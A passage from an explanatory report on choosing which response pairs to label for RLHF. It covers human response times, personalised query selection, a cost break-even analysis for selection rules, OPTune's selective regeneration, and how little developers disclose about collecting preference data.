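Doubling the difference from 1.5 to 3 barely changes the choices but almost halves the response time. On close pairs, response time hardly changes with the difference. *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (2024) also finds that response times help most when preferences are strong, and using them sped up learning in its simulations on three real datasets. Response times are therefore more useful with rules that choose wide-gap pairs, where the labels alone are predictable, than with rules that choose close pairs.

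Response times could also help when people disagree. Suppose 65% of people prefer A by 1.5 units of reward and 35% prefer B by 4. A wins 54% of comparisons, although B's average reward is about 0.4 higher. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Echenique, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) turns each choice and its response time into an estimate of $v$ whose errors average out to zero. With enough labels, the average of these estimates approaches the population's average preference, even if every person is anonymous and labels only one pair. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) argues that response times also let a reward model adapt to new people, which choices alone don't always allow.

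The practical gain from using response times is unproven. Echenique and colleagues tested real choices between money now and money later. The cosine similarity between the estimated preferences and the average of participants' individual preferences was about 0.998 with response times and 0.994 without, where 1 is a perfect match. The theory also assumes that everyone is equally cautious, with the same $b$.

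Judging two long responses is very different from choosing a sum of money. Reading 1,000 words may take minutes, and Wang and colleagues encouraged their labellers to look up facts online. A slow answer may also reflect care as much as doubt. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) found that re-reading was more common among labellers who agreed, while going back and forth between the two responses was more common among those who disagreed. Echenique and colleagues note that standard preference datasets for language models don't yet record response times, so it is hard to check how much these problems matter.

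### Queries for one person

If people want different things, the most useful query may depend on who answers it. *Sample-efficient Personalization of Large Language Model Alignment with Multidimensional User Preference Data* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses a person's past choices to avoid asking questions that person has already answered indirectly. A model scores responses on correctness, completeness, clarity, conciseness and reasoning, so each past choice shows a trade-off the person accepted.

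Suppose a user chose a response that was 0.2 better on correctness and 0.1 worse on clarity than the alternative, and in another comparison chose one that was 0.1 better on correctness and equally clear. If a new response is 0.3 better on correctness and 0.1 worse on clarity, the difference is the sum of the two earlier ones, so the method infers that the user would prefer it. If it were only 0.1 better on correctness and 0.1 worse on clarity, the earlier choices wouldn't determine the preference. The method discards candidates that lose to another candidate under every trade-off consistent with the past choices. It then asks the user to compare the pair whose ranking varies most across those trade-offs.

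With the same number of queries, a seven-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model scored 60.7 on AlpacaEval 2 using this method, 59.0 using online DPO, and 59.1 using an active selection rule without the personal trade-offs. Removing either the filter or the rule for choosing among the remaining pairs eliminated the gain. However, a language model played the user. In the test of personalisation, three other language models played different users and also judged the results. Real people are less consistent, and few would answer thousands of queries about their own tastes.

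### When selection pays for itself

Drawing sixteen candidates and scoring them uses computation to save labels. Suppose random choice needs $N$ labels to reach a given quality and a selection rule needs $fN$. Let $c_L$ be the cost of labelling a random pair, $k$ how many times as long a selected pair takes to judge, $c_G$ the cost of generating a response, $n$ the number of candidates, and $F$ the cost of building and tuning the rule. Scoring costs so little that the formula can ignore it. Selection is cheaper when

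$$N\big[(1-fk)\,c_L-(fn-2)\,c_G\big]>F$$

The table assumes that selection saves 20% of labels, uses sixteen candidates at a tenth of a cent each, and costs 50,000 dollars to set up. The crowd worker's price of about 74 cents per usable judgement is based on the 14 dollars an hour that workers were paid in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*. The expert's price is an assumption.

| Labeller | Cost per label | Break-even $N$, same judging time | Break-even $N$, 20% longer | Break-even $N$, 25% longer |
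|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | Almost nothing | Never | Never | Never |
| Crowd worker | $0.74 | 360,000 | 2.7 million | Never |
| Expert | $20 | 12,500 | 63,000 | Never |

With human labellers, the computation hardly matters. At two dollars per GPU-hour, AERO's extra computation cost less than a fifth of a cent for each label it saved compared with online DPO. A rule's value depends mainly on whether $fk$ is below 1. A rule that saves a fifth of the labels loses its advantage if the pairs it picks take a quarter longer to judge. Experiments with simulated labellers can't measure how long people take to judge those pairs.

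Selecting which responses to label is most attractive for expert labels, which are expensive and scarce. Wang and colleagues required labellers to have a relevant degree for science questions and software engineering experience for code. But a reward model may be least accurate on the subjects that need experts, so its uncertainty estimates need checking on those subjects first.

If a reward model provides the labels, it makes more sense to save computation. In *OPTune*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2024) found that generating responses took 71.8% of the time in online DPO, training 28.1% and scoring 0.1%. Their method regenerates responses only for the prompts whose responses had the lowest rewards, and reuses the old pairs for the rest. It cut generation by 30% to 50% and made training 1.27 to 1.56 times as fast, with similar results. Eight people who rated a sample of the responses preferred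 OPTune's 24% of the time and those from regenerating responses to random prompts 15% of the time. They saw little difference between OPTune and regenerating everything.

OPTune relies on the finding that prompts in the lower half by reward produced 68.6% of the next round's improvement. Part of this may be chance, since a prompt that gets an unusually low-scoring response will tend to get a better one next time, even without training. With human labellers, reusing pairs would also save labels, but the developer would still need a reward model to rank the prompts.

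### What developers disclose

Leading developers have published very little about how they choose responses for people to label. Lambert calls the collection of preference data one of the most opaque parts of RLHF. As of 2026, he knows of no open model whose developers have released all its human preference data along with the methods used to collect it. The balance between human and AI labels used to train the latest models is also unknown.

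The best-documented recent examples are datasets. For HelpSteer3-Preference, NVIDIA paired responses from two different models out of a pool of 17. For Community Alignment, which has 233,319 comparisons, Zhang, Milli and colleagues at Meta asked models for responses with diverse values. Neither description mentions choosing pairs by a reward model's uncertainty or predicted reward gap, and neither shows how NVIDIA or Meta collects labels for its own products.

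Companies also collect comparisons from users. The two similar responses that Lambert received came from different test versions of ChatGPT, but companies may use such comparisons to evaluate models rather than train them. Wang and colleagues noted in 2025 that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were still hiring human specialists to label data, but this does not show which responses the specialists saw or whether anyone used a selection rule to pick them.
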